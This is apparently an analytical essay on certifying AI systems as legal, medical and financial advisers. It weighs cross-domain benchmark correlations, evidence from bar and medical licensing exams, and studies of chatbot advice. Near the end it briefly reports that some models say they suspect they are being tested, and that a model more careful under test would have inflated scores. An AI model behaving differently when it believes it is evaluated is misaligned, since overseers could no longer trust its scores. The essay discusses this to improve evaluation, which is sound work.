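Models' scores in two domains can be perfectly correlated even if every model passes in one domain and fails in the other. Suppose ten models take an exam in medicine and another in foreclosure law, each with a pass mark of 85%. In medicine, their scores run from 86% to 95%, one point apart. In foreclosure law, every model scores exactly 20 points lower, so the scores run from 66% to 75%. All ten pass in medicine and fail in law, but they rank in the same order on both exams, the correlation between their scores is 1, and factor analysis would find a single factor.

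An authority could rely on a single examination if it knew how much scores differ between domains. If it knew that law scores run 20 points below medical scores, for example, it could work out a model's law score from its medical score. To learn the size of the gap, however, the authority would have to give both examinations to at least some models, and it would then have to assume that the gap will be the same for the next model.

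Even a stable relationship leaves errors near the pass mark. If scores in both domains have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of r, the typical error in predicting one from the other is

10 × √(1 − r²).

The typical prediction error is about 4 points at Xie and colleagues' median of 0.916, and about 6 at Zhu's average of 0.79. If errors are normally distributed, a model predicted to score three points above the pass mark would really have failed about 23% of the time with the smaller error and 31% with the larger. An authority could reasonably skip the second examination for a model that it expected to pass by 20 points, but not for the borderline candidates that examinations are meant to sort out.

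### The same models in several professions

*The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading models on 100 realistic tasks in each of four jobs: corporate lawyer, primary care physician, investment banking associate and management consultant. Professionals wrote the tasks and a list of criteria for each, and another AI model checked how many criteria each answer met.

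In November 2025 all ten models scored higher in law than in medicine or banking. The law scores ran from 61.8% to 77.9%, the medical scores from 52.1% to 65.5% and the banking scores from 42.0% to 63.0%. With a pass mark of 68%, nine of the ten would have qualified in law and none in any other job. These results are fairly close to the invented example above.

The models' order changed more than the large studies would suggest. Bencheck and colleagues' published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.7 between law and medicine but only about 0.2 between law and banking, although the researchers describe the models' ranks as "fairly consistent" across jobs. OpenAI's GPT 5.1 came second in law and ninth in banking, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first in banking and tied for eighth in law. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but one would expect lower correlations among strong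 models of similar age.

The gaps between domains also differ from model to model. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 14 models on tasks from finance, law and other fields, again marked against experts' criteria. GPT-5.4 scored 84.65% in finance and 64.79% in law, a gap of about 20 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 in law (65.54%) but much lower in finance (73.25%). Some older models did better in law than in finance, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 47.3% in law and 30.3% in finance. An authority therefore could not work out a model's law score by subtracting a fixed number from its finance score. The sample is modest, at 245 tasks across seven fields, and it contained too few medical tasks for separate results.

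The gaps move over time too. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index*, the live leaderboard of the company behind Bencheck and colleagues' test, showed these best scores in November 2026:

| Job | Best score, November 2025 | Best score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate law | 77.9% | 79.7% |
| Primary care medicine | 65.5% | 76.8% |
| Investment banking | 63.0% | 83.6% |
| Management consulting | 64.0% | 87.0% |

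Banking gained about 20 points in a year and law about 2, so law went from first place to third. Changes in how Mercor grades the answers could explain some of this difference, but probably not all of it. Scores rose even faster on the long tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law that *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) introduced in January. The best score was 24.0% then and 84.2% by November. An authority that measured the gap between two professions and relied on that measurement a year later would have made serious mistakes.

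Some evidence suggests that AI models rank in the same order in every field. In July 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis published separate indices for six fields, including law, medicine and finance, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first in all of them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Below the top few models, however, the order changed considerably from field to field. The indices may also understate the differences between fields. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives 30% of the weight in the finance index to general office skills such as planning and using tools. If the other indices contain a similar component, being good at office work raises a model's score in every field.

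A developer's safeguards can make an AI perform worse in one domain than in another, even if it knows both equally well. Claude Fable 5 sometimes refuses questions in areas that its developer considers risky, such as biology. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the evaluation company Vals AI in which another model retried the refused questions. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures instead, the score on a set of graduate science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, while the overall index barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%. If a developer became more cautious about drug doses, a medical adviser's performance could change just as sharply without a noticeable change in the system's general score or its law results.

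Scores in all these comparisons depend on how hard each test is, so they cannot establish that current models are "better at law than medicine". Nobody has shown that 77% on Mercor's medical tasks represents less skill than 80% on its legal ones, since the doctors may have written harder tasks. The case for separate examinations is less affected, because a certifier needs to know whether a system meets the standard for safe advice in each domain, not how its skill in one compares with its skill in the other. The results above suggest that a pass in one domain is an unreliable guide to a pass in the other.

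### Tasks within a profession

Several of the proposed schemes would certify functions or tasks because they expect competence to be uneven within a profession. It is very uneven. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* collects results for the same models on many tests, including some that other companies built. Google's Gemini 4 Argon appears on enough of them for a rough comparison:

| Domain | Kind of task | Gemini 4 Argon's score |
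|---|---|---|
| Law | Single questions from corporate practice, with documents | 78.5% |
| Law | Finished memos and marked-up contracts (Harvey LAB) | 27.4% |
| Finance | Single questions from investment banking, with documents | 83.6% |
| Finance | Accounting with spreadsheets and accounting software | 71.5% |
| Finance | Customer support at a bank | 58.1% |
| Medicine | Single questions from primary care, with documents | about 75% |
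| Medicine | Multiple-choice questions with clinical images | 66.7% |

(The primary care figure is calculated from the model's average over all four jobs.) On the same kind of task, scores in the three domains differ by about 8 points. Within finance, scores differ by about 25 points, and within law by about 51. Anthropic's models show a similar spread in law. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* ranks that model first of 151 on LegalBench, a collection of mostly short legal problems, with 88.56%. Its successor scored 55.29% on a test of legal research and 6.67% on Harvey's test of agents doing legal work, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

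Scoring rules probably exaggerate the spread. On Mercor's single questions, an answer earns partial credit for each criterion it meets, and the law questions in Bencheck and colleagues' set have about 14 criteria each. If a model met each criterion 78.5% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 14 in only about 3% of cases. The same work could score 78.5% with partial credit and 3% under a rule that requires every criterion to be met. Neither rule is obviously right for advice. A letter about the foreclosure that gets 13 things right and the filing deadline wrong may be worthless to the homeowner, but one that only omits a polite closing line is fine.

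Other comparisons suggest that the spread is not just an effect of scoring, and models seem to do worse at consultation than at exam questions. GPT-6 Astra scores 86.8% on multiple-choice medical questions with images but 64.5% on HealthBench Professional, which covers consulting with clinicians, writing documents for them and helping with their research. *LexRubric* (2026) tested 18 models on Chinese legal tasks and found that most of the strong ones did better on judicial examination questions than on legal consultation. Consultation is close to advisory competence because it requires a model to work out what the person wants, put the facts in order and recommend something the person can do.

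Some of these weaknesses affect more than one domain. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, yet good models still had trouble with simple puzzles. In a game of searching boxes for hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when given only a picture of the boxes and 0.989 when given text as well, although the text added no new information. A model with that weakness might misread photographs of both foreclosure notices and tax bills.

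Admitting ignorance is another such skill. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult factual questions from six domains, including law, health and business, to 36 models and told them to answer only if confident. GPT-5 tied for the most correct answers, at 39%, but on the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time rather than declining or giving a partly correct one. Claude 4.1 Opus got slightly fewer right (36%) but scored best overall because it guessed less often. A model's general capability did not reliably predict its score. Performance also varied by domain, with models from three different companies leading in the six domains. These models are now old, so we can infer little from these figures about current systems, but they show that the habit of guessing can vary separately from knowledge.

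The domain alone therefore looks like a poor unit for certification, because an AI adviser's competence also depends on the kind of task, which often seems to matter more than the subject. People's competence is uneven too, yet their licences are broad. A doctor's licence usually covers far more of medicine than any one doctor is good at. This works tolerably well because doctors tend to know which patients to refer. It is less safe to assume that an AI system that guesses will know which cases to pass on.

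Certifiers still need domains for testing knowledge, because a test of drug interactions does not show whether a system knows foreclosure deadlines. A certifier could test each body of knowledge separately and test skills such as reading documents, asking for missing facts and admitting ignorance across all domains. Within a domain, it could set a minimum score for each kind of task instead of averaging the scores. With an average, a system that explains foreclosure law very well could pass even if it drafts bad court papers, and a homeowner may need help with both.

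## What bar and board examinations show about people

Aspiring doctors and lawyers have taken written examinations for about a century, and researchers have followed many who passed to see how their patients and clients fared. The results are the longest record available on the second premise, that tests given in advance can measure competence to advise.

### How examiners build a test

Examiners usually begin by asking practitioners what they do, how often each task comes up and how much harm a mistake would cause. They turn the answers into a content outline, which fixes the share of questions on each subject. Specialists write the questions, and examiners try them out on real candidates without counting them toward the score. A useful question is one that strong candidates get right more often than weak candidates do. If nearly everyone gets a question right, it does little to separate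 the candidates, so examiners tend to drop it.

Experts then set the pass mark. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) reports that the Medical Council of Canada adapted the Nedelsky method for its written licensing exam. In the basic method, each judge pictures a candidate who only just deserves to pass. If that candidate could rule out three of the five options in a multiple-choice question, she would have to guess between the other two, so the question adds half a mark to the judge's total. If she could rule out all four wrong options, it adds a full mark. The pass mark is the average of the judges' totals.

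Some pass marks are less well justified. California kept its bar examination's pass mark at 1440 out of 2000 for decades because that roughly matched an older requirement of 70%. *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* (Anderson and Muller, 2019) recounts that the State Bar's executive director told legislators there was "no good answer" to why the mark was 1440. Most states at the time set theirs between 1330 and 1360.

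### Knowing and doing

In 1990 the medical educator George Miller divided clinical competence into four levels. The homeowner's blood-pressure tablets can illustrate them:

| Level | What the doctor does | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | States that ibuprofen can interfere with some blood-pressure drugs | Factual question |
| Knows how | Reads a written case that mentions ibuprofen and decides what to change | Written case |
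| Shows how | Asks an actor playing the patient which painkillers she takes, and explains the risk | Observed consultation |
| Does | Asks real patients, on a busy day with nobody watching | Records, complaints and patients' results |

A written paper normally reaches only the first two levels. Canada's clinical skills examination reaches the third, because doctors watch the candidate deal with 20 simulated cases. Much of a lawyer's real work is written, so a bar examination in which candidates draft a document from a supplied file reaches the third level for drafting, though not for interviewing a client.

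### Doctors' scores and their patients

Several large studies have found that patients of doctors with higher examination scores have slightly lower death rates. Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (*The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, 2014) studied doctors trained outside the United States. Patients of those who had scored lower on the US licensing examination had higher death rates about a decade later.

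Researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which has an obvious interest in the answer, have since studied a broader group. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) analysed 150,907 patients treated by 1,744 doctors in Pennsylvania hospitals for five serious conditions, including heart failure and stroke. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score was associated with 6% lower odds that a patient died in hospital (95% confidence interval, 1% to 11%). Since 2.7% of all the patients died, that is about 25 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 27.

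The same analysis shows how much the scores leave out. Patients of foreign-trained doctors had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of US graduates with the same scores, a difference as large as the one associated with three standard deviations of examination score. The two groups may have treated patients who differed in ways the data did not record, but the same could be true of high and low scorers.

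Doctors who score high on certification examinations tend to get jobs at better hospitals, which could explain part of the link between scores and patient deaths. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, therefore compared doctors within the same hospital. They followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the specialty board's certification examination had a seven-day death rate 8% lower than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter, or about three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays.

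Gray and colleagues also had supervisors' ratings of the same doctors at the end of residency, the years of supervised hospital training after medical school. The ratings did not predict how patients fared. Patients of highly rated doctors died slightly more often than patients of poorly rated ones, but the difference was well within chance. This is a problem for the proposals to license medical AI, which rely more on supervised practice than on examinations. Supervisors may be reluctant to mark down a colleague they see every day. If so, people reviewing an AI's cases might be more candid, but a licensing authority would still be wise to count errors and patients' results rather than collect general impressions.

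Other medical tests show a similar pattern. ABIM (2025), the US board that certifies specialists in internal medicine, reports fewer early deaths and readmissions among patients of doctors who scored higher on its continuing knowledge assessment. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links poor results in postgraduate examinations to later sanctions.

None of these studies shows that introducing an examination makes patients safer. Archer, Lynn and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, reviewed 73 papers and found evidence on validity in only 24. They found correlations between scores and some outcomes, but no comparison of patients' results before and after a country introduced an examination. They also cite the objection that nearly everyone who takes the US examination eventually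 passes, which would mean it keeps few people out. But the data on practising doctors exclude people who never passed, so the link between scores and results may be stronger across all candidates than among those who passed.

A certifier of AI systems could accept less than Archer and colleagues were looking for. The examination would not have to improve any system, as long as it separated safer systems from more dangerous ones and people used the safer ones. Correlations are the right kind of evidence that an examination can separate them, if those correlations hold for AI systems as well as for doctors.

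### Which questions predict complaints

Tamblyn and colleagues followed 3,424 doctors who took the Canadian clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and later practised in Ontario or Quebec. They had separate scores for different skills, so they could see which parts of the examination predicted complaints to regulators. By 2005 the regulators had judged 696 complaints against these doctors valid, and 17% of the doctors had at least one.

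Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication drew 4.26 valid complaints per 100 years of practice, against 2.51 for the top quarter. The written paper hardly measured this skill. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with communication scores, though this was partly because the examiners assessed communication in just three or four of the 20 cases, which made the scores unreliable. Dividing by the square root of the two tests' reliabilities multiplied together estimates the correlation between perfectly reliable tests:

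0.14 / √(0.92 × 0.41) ≈ 0.23

Even after this correction, a certifier could not infer how well a doctor talks to patients from how well she does on paper.

Tests higher up Miller's scale did not always predict complaints better. The clinical skills examination also scored how well doctors gathered information from the patient and worked out what was wrong, and neither score was related to complaints. The strongest predictor was a section of the written paper with 36 to 40 "key feature" problems, which cover only the decisions where doctors tend to make mistakes that affect patients. Scoring two standard deviations lower on this section went with 51% more complaints, compared with 38% for communication and 25% for ordinary multiple-choice questions.

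Covering the mistakes people really make seems to matter at least as much for a test as looking like practice. But patients complain about what they can notice, and they notice rudeness more easily than a wrong dose, so communication scores may predict complaints better than they predict harm.

### Lawyers' scores and discipline

The evidence in law is weaker, mainly because nobody routinely records whether a client got good advice. Researchers have mostly used professional discipline instead. Anderson and Muller used the public records of 240,707 California lawyers to estimate that a lawyer who just passed with a bar exam score of 1440 had an 8.8% chance of discipline over a 35-year career. They estimated a 19% chance for someone admitted at 1330, a pass mark that law school deans had proposed.

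Anderson and Muller did not have individual bar exam scores, so they assigned each lawyer an average for her law school, which they estimated from the school's admission test results. One objection is that graduates of low-scoring schools may more often work alone for individual clients, and such lawyers are disciplined more often whatever their scores. A separate check doesn't use the estimated scores, but the same objection applies to it. It compares lawyers admitted in December, most of whom passed at the first attempt, with those admitted in June, many of whom had failed before. From the difference, Anderson and Muller calculated discipline rates of about 4% for people who passed first time and over 12% for people who had needed another attempt. They don't claim that low scores cause misconduct.

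*Examining the California Cut Score (2020)*, however, compared data from up to 48 jurisdictions and found no relationship between the bar exam pass mark and complaints, charges or discipline against lawyers. But discipline rates differ about tenfold between states, which could easily hide a modest effect of the pass mark.

A rule change provides a better test than either comparison. In the 1980s, four states began requiring a bar examination for graduates of certain law schools who could previously be admitted without one. *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) used this change to estimate the examination's effect. Lawyers admitted with and without the examination received public sanctions at similar rates during their first decade in practice, and only modest differences appeared later.

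Discipline is a crude measure because clients seldom complain about mistakes they cannot detect. In a Nevada study, David Faigman and colleagues therefore asked supervisors, peers and judges to rate new lawyers on 26 skills, and 524 lawyers took part. Lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher on the bar examination received ratings about 4% higher from judges, 2% higher from supervisors and no higher from peers. The researchers concluded that the examination does not meaningfully predict effectiveness.

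That conclusion may be too strong. Four per cent of a five-point scale is 0.2 points, and whether that is a lot depends on how widely the ratings vary. The lawyers' ratings of themselves had a standard deviation of only 0.44. The lawyers also chose their own raters and probably left out their harshest critics. The medical researchers treated a 6% difference in the odds of death as support for their examination, while the Nevada researchers treated a 4% difference in ratings as a reason to doubt theirs. The two percentages measure different things, but both effects are small, and the researchers disagree partly about how well a test should predict performance before it can keep someone out of a profession.

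### Recent reforms

Bar examiners are moving towards tests of what lawyers do. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes most of the questions US states use, scheduled the first sitting of its NextGen examination for July 2026. The new examination requires less memorised law and more applied skill, though it keeps multiple-choice questions and a tight time limit. Oregon has gone further and, since 2024, has let graduates skip the examination if they complete 675 hours of supervised legal work and submit a portfolio of it for the bar examiners to grade.

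Nevada is combining the two approaches. In May 2025 the state's Supreme Court approved a new licensing examination with three parts: a multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, a test of practical tasks, and a period of supervised practice in which candidates work with clients under a licensed lawyer (Weatherford, 2025, *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*). UC Law SF (2025), Faigman's law school, credits the Nevada study with spurring the change.

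American medicine has moved in the opposite direction. In 2021 the US licensing examination permanently dropped its clinical skills test, the part that reached Miller's third level, which was already suspended during the pandemic. Foreign-trained doctors must now show their clinical skills in other ways. *Validating ECFMG Certification Policy Changes Using ACGME Milestones* compared 13,621 of them who started residencies between 2021 and 2023, and found no significant difference in early ratings between those who had taken the old test and those who had not. This is weak evidence against the test, because the ratings came from supervisors, and Gray and colleagues found such ratings unrelated to patients' deaths. Doctors who had once failed the old test did get slightly lower ratings, so the test had detected some difference between doctors.

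### What the examination leaves to other safeguards

An examination is only one of several safeguards on human professionals. Before a lawyer can practice, her teachers have watched her work for three years and a committee has checked her record for dishonesty. Once she is practicing, clients can sue her for negligence, and serious misconduct can end her career. Doctors also spend years treating patients under supervision. The studies above followed people under most of these safeguards, so they cannot show how well a high score would predict good advice without them.

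Some of the safeguards have counterparts for AI systems. A developer can arrange a supervised period, as several of the licensing proposals require, and reviewers could complete it quickly because one model can handle many cases at once. Clients might be able to sue the company, although the law on this is unsettled. Character checks are harder to copy because they draw on years of conduct outside the exam room, and a newly released model has no such history. A doctor who is unsure of a dose also has a career to protect, which is a personal reason to look it up. A model has no career to lose, so the developer has to build in that caution beforehand. The threat of losing sales gives the company a reason to do so, but only if customers can detect careless advice.

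Examinations for people also assume that someone who can answer hard questions can do the ordinary things that nobody tests. This is so safe to assume about people that examiners rarely state it. A candidate who can manage kidney failure on paper can presumably read a label and notice that the patient has changed the subject. Examiners also drop questions that nearly every candidate gets right, so the exam concentrates on what people find hard. AI systems can fail at things people find easy. GPT-5, for example, did much worse at a simple box-searching game when it had only a picture to work from.

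Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that examiners refined licensing examinations over decades by observing people, and that there is no compelling reason to assume the same questions serve the same purpose for AI models. The pass mark is also affected, because a Nedelsky judge can picture which wrong answers a borderline doctor would rule out, having taught some, but has no comparable experience of borderline AIs. Key feature problems would also need rewriting around the mistakes AI systems make, which someone would first have to collect.

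A certifier would then have to check whether scores predict results for AI systems, but the methods used for people work poorly for them. Abulela and colleagues compared 1,744 doctors. Far fewer AI systems are in wide use, and many share an underlying model, so a correlation across them would be imprecise. Outcomes could also take too long to appear. Anderson and Muller found that very few lawyers were disciplined in their first ten years, and few AI models stay in service for anywhere near that long.

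In other ways AI systems are easier to study than people. A chatbot's real consultations already take place in writing, so examiners can test it at Miller's third level with simulated clients and without an examination hall. A popular system also advises more people in a week than a doctor sees in a lifetime, so even rare harms could show up quickly if someone recorded them. Researchers could also randomly assign willing clients to systems with different scores, all above some minimum standard, and compare the clients' outcomes. Norcini and colleagues regretted that they could not run such an experiment with doctors.

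## Whether benchmark scores track the quality of AI advice

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Examination, which most US states use to license lawyers. That was enough to pass in all of those states, and OpenAI put the score around the 90th percentile of human candidates.

Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, disputed the percentile in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*. It rested on February sittings in Illinois, which attract many people who failed the previous July. Against other groups, GPT-4 looks less impressive:

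| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | GPT-4's percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| July candidates | just under 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject this conclusion. Tech Brew (2024) reports that Martínez could reproduce the multiple-choice result but doubted the essay marks because the researchers had not used trained bar graders.

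This argument doesn't matter if certification requires only an ordinary pass mark, which GPT-4 cleared either way. It would matter a good deal under a rule like the one Bergman proposes for medicine, which requires the median human score. GPT-4 would have met that requirement when compared with first-time candidates, but narrowly missed it when compared with those who passed.

Models have since come close to full marks on several professional tests, although recent results on the bar exam are scarce. Witherspoon, Aye and Hao found in *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) that GPT-5 answered 93.4% of a sample exam in US privacy law correctly, where about 83% is a safe pass. Kucharski reports in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence, an AI service for doctors, announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. Zhao, Yang and colleagues tested ten models on 319 questions about medical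 guidelines in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), and each model got between 311 and 318 right.

Kucharski asks whether people would have dismissed the examination as unrepresentative if OpenEvidence had done badly, or treated the result as a weakness to fix. People could claim that either result confirmed their view, but a low score does seem more informative than a high one. A model can't warn the homeowner that ibuprofen interferes with some blood-pressure drugs if it lacks that information, but even with it, the model may never ask which painkillers she takes.

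### Examination questions and hospital records

Inioluwa Deborah Raji criticised medical examination benchmarks in a 2025 article with Daneshjou and Alsentzer. She explains in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that when a benchmark misrepresents the task, people decide to deploy a system based on information that does not describe how they will use it.

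Alaa, Raji and colleagues checked this against the records of a large academic hospital. They started with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. The correct answer is typically a drug or a diagnosis, so they looked for ten doctors' notes with the same drug or diagnosis in a real patient's plan. They then gave seven models the questions and the matched cases.

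The models scored between 49% and 75% on the questions and between 24% and 48% on the cases. Llama 3 did best on the cases with 48%, although it got only 54% of the questions right. GPT-4 got 71% of the questions right and 28% of the cases. Across the seven models, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.06 between the two scores. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, but excluding GPT-4 raises the correlation only to about 0.18. Seven models are too few to tell a weak relationship from a moderate one, but the results show no sign of the strong relationship a certifier would want.

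Alaa and colleagues also asked whether a correct answer to a particular question predicted success on the matching cases. On average, models got 36% of all the cases right, and 45% of those whose matching question they had answered correctly. Alaa and colleagues regard this as little improvement. The nine-point difference has some predictive value, but a certificate would need to predict success much better than that.

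Part of the weakness may come from how questions were matched to notes. A question about a textbook case of heart failure and a note in which heart failure is one of six problems share an answer, but they are different tasks. MedQA also lists answer options, which a patient's notes do not, and covers diagnosis more and treatment less than doctors' notes do.

### Harder versions of the same test

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark allows a cleaner comparison because the same ten models took three kinds of test. Each score is the share of available marks earned, and an answer with a serious safety error earns no marks.

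| Level | Material | Scores of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 multiple-choice questions | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standardised scenarios | 852 short cases that state the question and supply the facts needed | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real-world scenarios | 365 full laboratory reports that do not say what the problem is | 0.182–0.447 |

The models' ranking changed too. OpenEvidence came seventh on the standardised scenarios and first on the real-world ones, while Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from second to seventh. The rank correlation between the two sets of scenarios was 0.19, though with ten models the true figure could be anywhere from −0.51 to 0.73. Scores on the guideline questions were too close to rank the models, with only seven questions separating the best from the worst.

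On the laboratory reports, the models were good at spotting the relevant abnormalities (0.770 on average) but bad at stating the rule that applied and its source (0.165). The second score is partly unfair because the marking scheme rewarded answers that named a source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the instructions never asked for one. The models did just as badly at recommending what to do next (0.160), which the credit for sources does not explain. They seldom made the serious errors on the examiners' list, so they lost marks mostly by leaving things out.

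The fall from 0.99 to 0.3 is limited evidence about the quality of AI advice. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how doctors would score, so 0.447 could be poor or respectable, and no patients took part. The results do show that scores on one written test are a bad guide to scores on a harder one, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that the easier test predicts good advice.

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models questions from official examinations for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, changing only the form of the questions. They altered some so that the model had to list every true statement instead of choosing among given combinations. In others they replaced the correct option with "None of the answers is correct". The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 28 percentage points lower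 on the altered questions in English and 31 points lower in Polish.

Some of that drop occurs because guessing is less likely to succeed in the new format. Someone who guesses among five options is right 20% of the time, but someone who guesses which of five statements are true has 31 possible answers to choose from, even knowing that at least one is true, and the researchers gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. The drop therefore overstates how much of the original scores came from something other than medical knowledge. On questions without options, which are closest to what the homeowner would ask, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63%. The study left out the leading commercial models, which might do much better.

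Lasik and colleagues also found that scores could depend heavily on the instructions. When they simplified the wording and restricted the form of the answer, the score of one medical model, Meditron3-70B, rose from 17% to 56% on the original questions, while the strongest model's score barely changed. This is another reason for certifiers to test the deployed system with its own instructions, since the underlying model's score may change when the instructions are worded differently.

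Patients' accounts are also messier than examination questions. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, tested seven models on tidy cases and then on versions with irrelevant detail, emotional language or contradictions. On the tidy cases, five of the seven got 39 of 40 questions about clinical priorities right. The models differed more on the contradictory cases. In one, laboratory results pointed to liver damage from alcohol but the patient firmly denied drinking. When the patient contradicted the evidence, GPT-5 abandoned about 27% of its initially correct judgements (nine cases) and DeepSeek about 6% (two cases). The ranking is shaky with so few cases, but the tidy cases would not have revealed the problem.

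### What happened when people used the chatbots

None of these tests involved a person who needed help. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Each participant read a scenario, such as a student getting a sudden severe headache at the cinema, and responded as though it were happening to them. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups each used a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

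When the researchers gave the models the full scenario and tested them alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

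The conversations show roughly where information was lost. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations with users, partly because users left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Many users also failed to pick out the right suggestion. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly more accurate.

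A medical licensing exam would not have predicted how poorly people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions from MedQA, a set of licensing exam questions, on the same conditions as their scenarios. In several scenarios, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

Participants in the trial were acting, for £2.25 each, and somebody with a real headache might explain it more or less carefully. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing facts, so the size of the gap in late 2026 is unknown. But the trial shows that a model can be capable of giving the right answer and still leave its users no better off, and a certifier would have to test newer models with people before assuming they do better.

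Old models are a general problem in this research. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif mapped 11,628 publications on language models in medicine and found 84 randomised trials (*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, 2026). The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, and 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating. Half of the trials did not report the exact version used, so nobody could tell which system a certificate based on their results would cover.

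Some trials are more favourable, especially when the user is a professional. In a randomised trial published in 2025, 92 physicians worked through five written cases about managing patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it scored 35.7%. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so the doctors who used it did about as well as the model. An earlier trial on diagnosis was less encouraging. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

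Evidence from real patients is scarcer. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported a comparison covering nearly 40,000 visits. Clinicians whose software included an AI check on their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to doctors who reviewed the records. Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries. This is good evidence that AI can catch clinicians' mistakes, though it comes partly from a company that sells AI. It is much weaker evidence about people who consult a chatbot on their own. Such trials seem even rarer for legal and financial advice, and much of the evidence on legal advice consists of benchmarks and lawyers' criticisms of chatbot transcripts.

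### Leaked questions and training to the test

Researchers call it contamination when test questions leak into a model's training data. Developers train models on huge collections of text that they mostly keep secret, as McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) note in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, so outsiders often can't check for contamination.

One indirect check for leaked questions is whether a model recognises the exact wording of old questions more readily than that of new ones. Lasik and colleagues did this with Polish examinations from 2015, 2020 and 2026. They found limited signs of exposure, which were no weaker for 2026, although those questions had had the least time to leak. The same models still did far worse on the altered questions. Leaks therefore do not seem to explain most of the drop, and keeping the questions secret would not have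 prevented it.

Even if the real questions never leak, a developer can train a model on thousands of similar ones until it learns habits that raise scores on that format. Lasik and colleagues found a crude example in MediPhi, a small medical model. When they altered the Polish questions to make "None of the answers is correct" the right answer, nearly every other model got worse, but MediPhi improved because it had a strong tendency to choose that option. A subtler habit could raise a score for years before anyone noticed.

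A certificate that lets a company sell its product would increase the temptation. Medical training can even make a model more likely to abandon correct judgements. In Shen and colleagues' contradictory cases, a small Qwen model abandoned 27% of its correct judgements, and a version with extra medical training abandoned 50%.

Some recent models also say they suspect they are being tested. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how careful it is with the public.

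### Right once, or right every time

AI models can answer the same question differently each time, so a single attempt may overstate or understate their ability. In a trial by Bean and colleagues, two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

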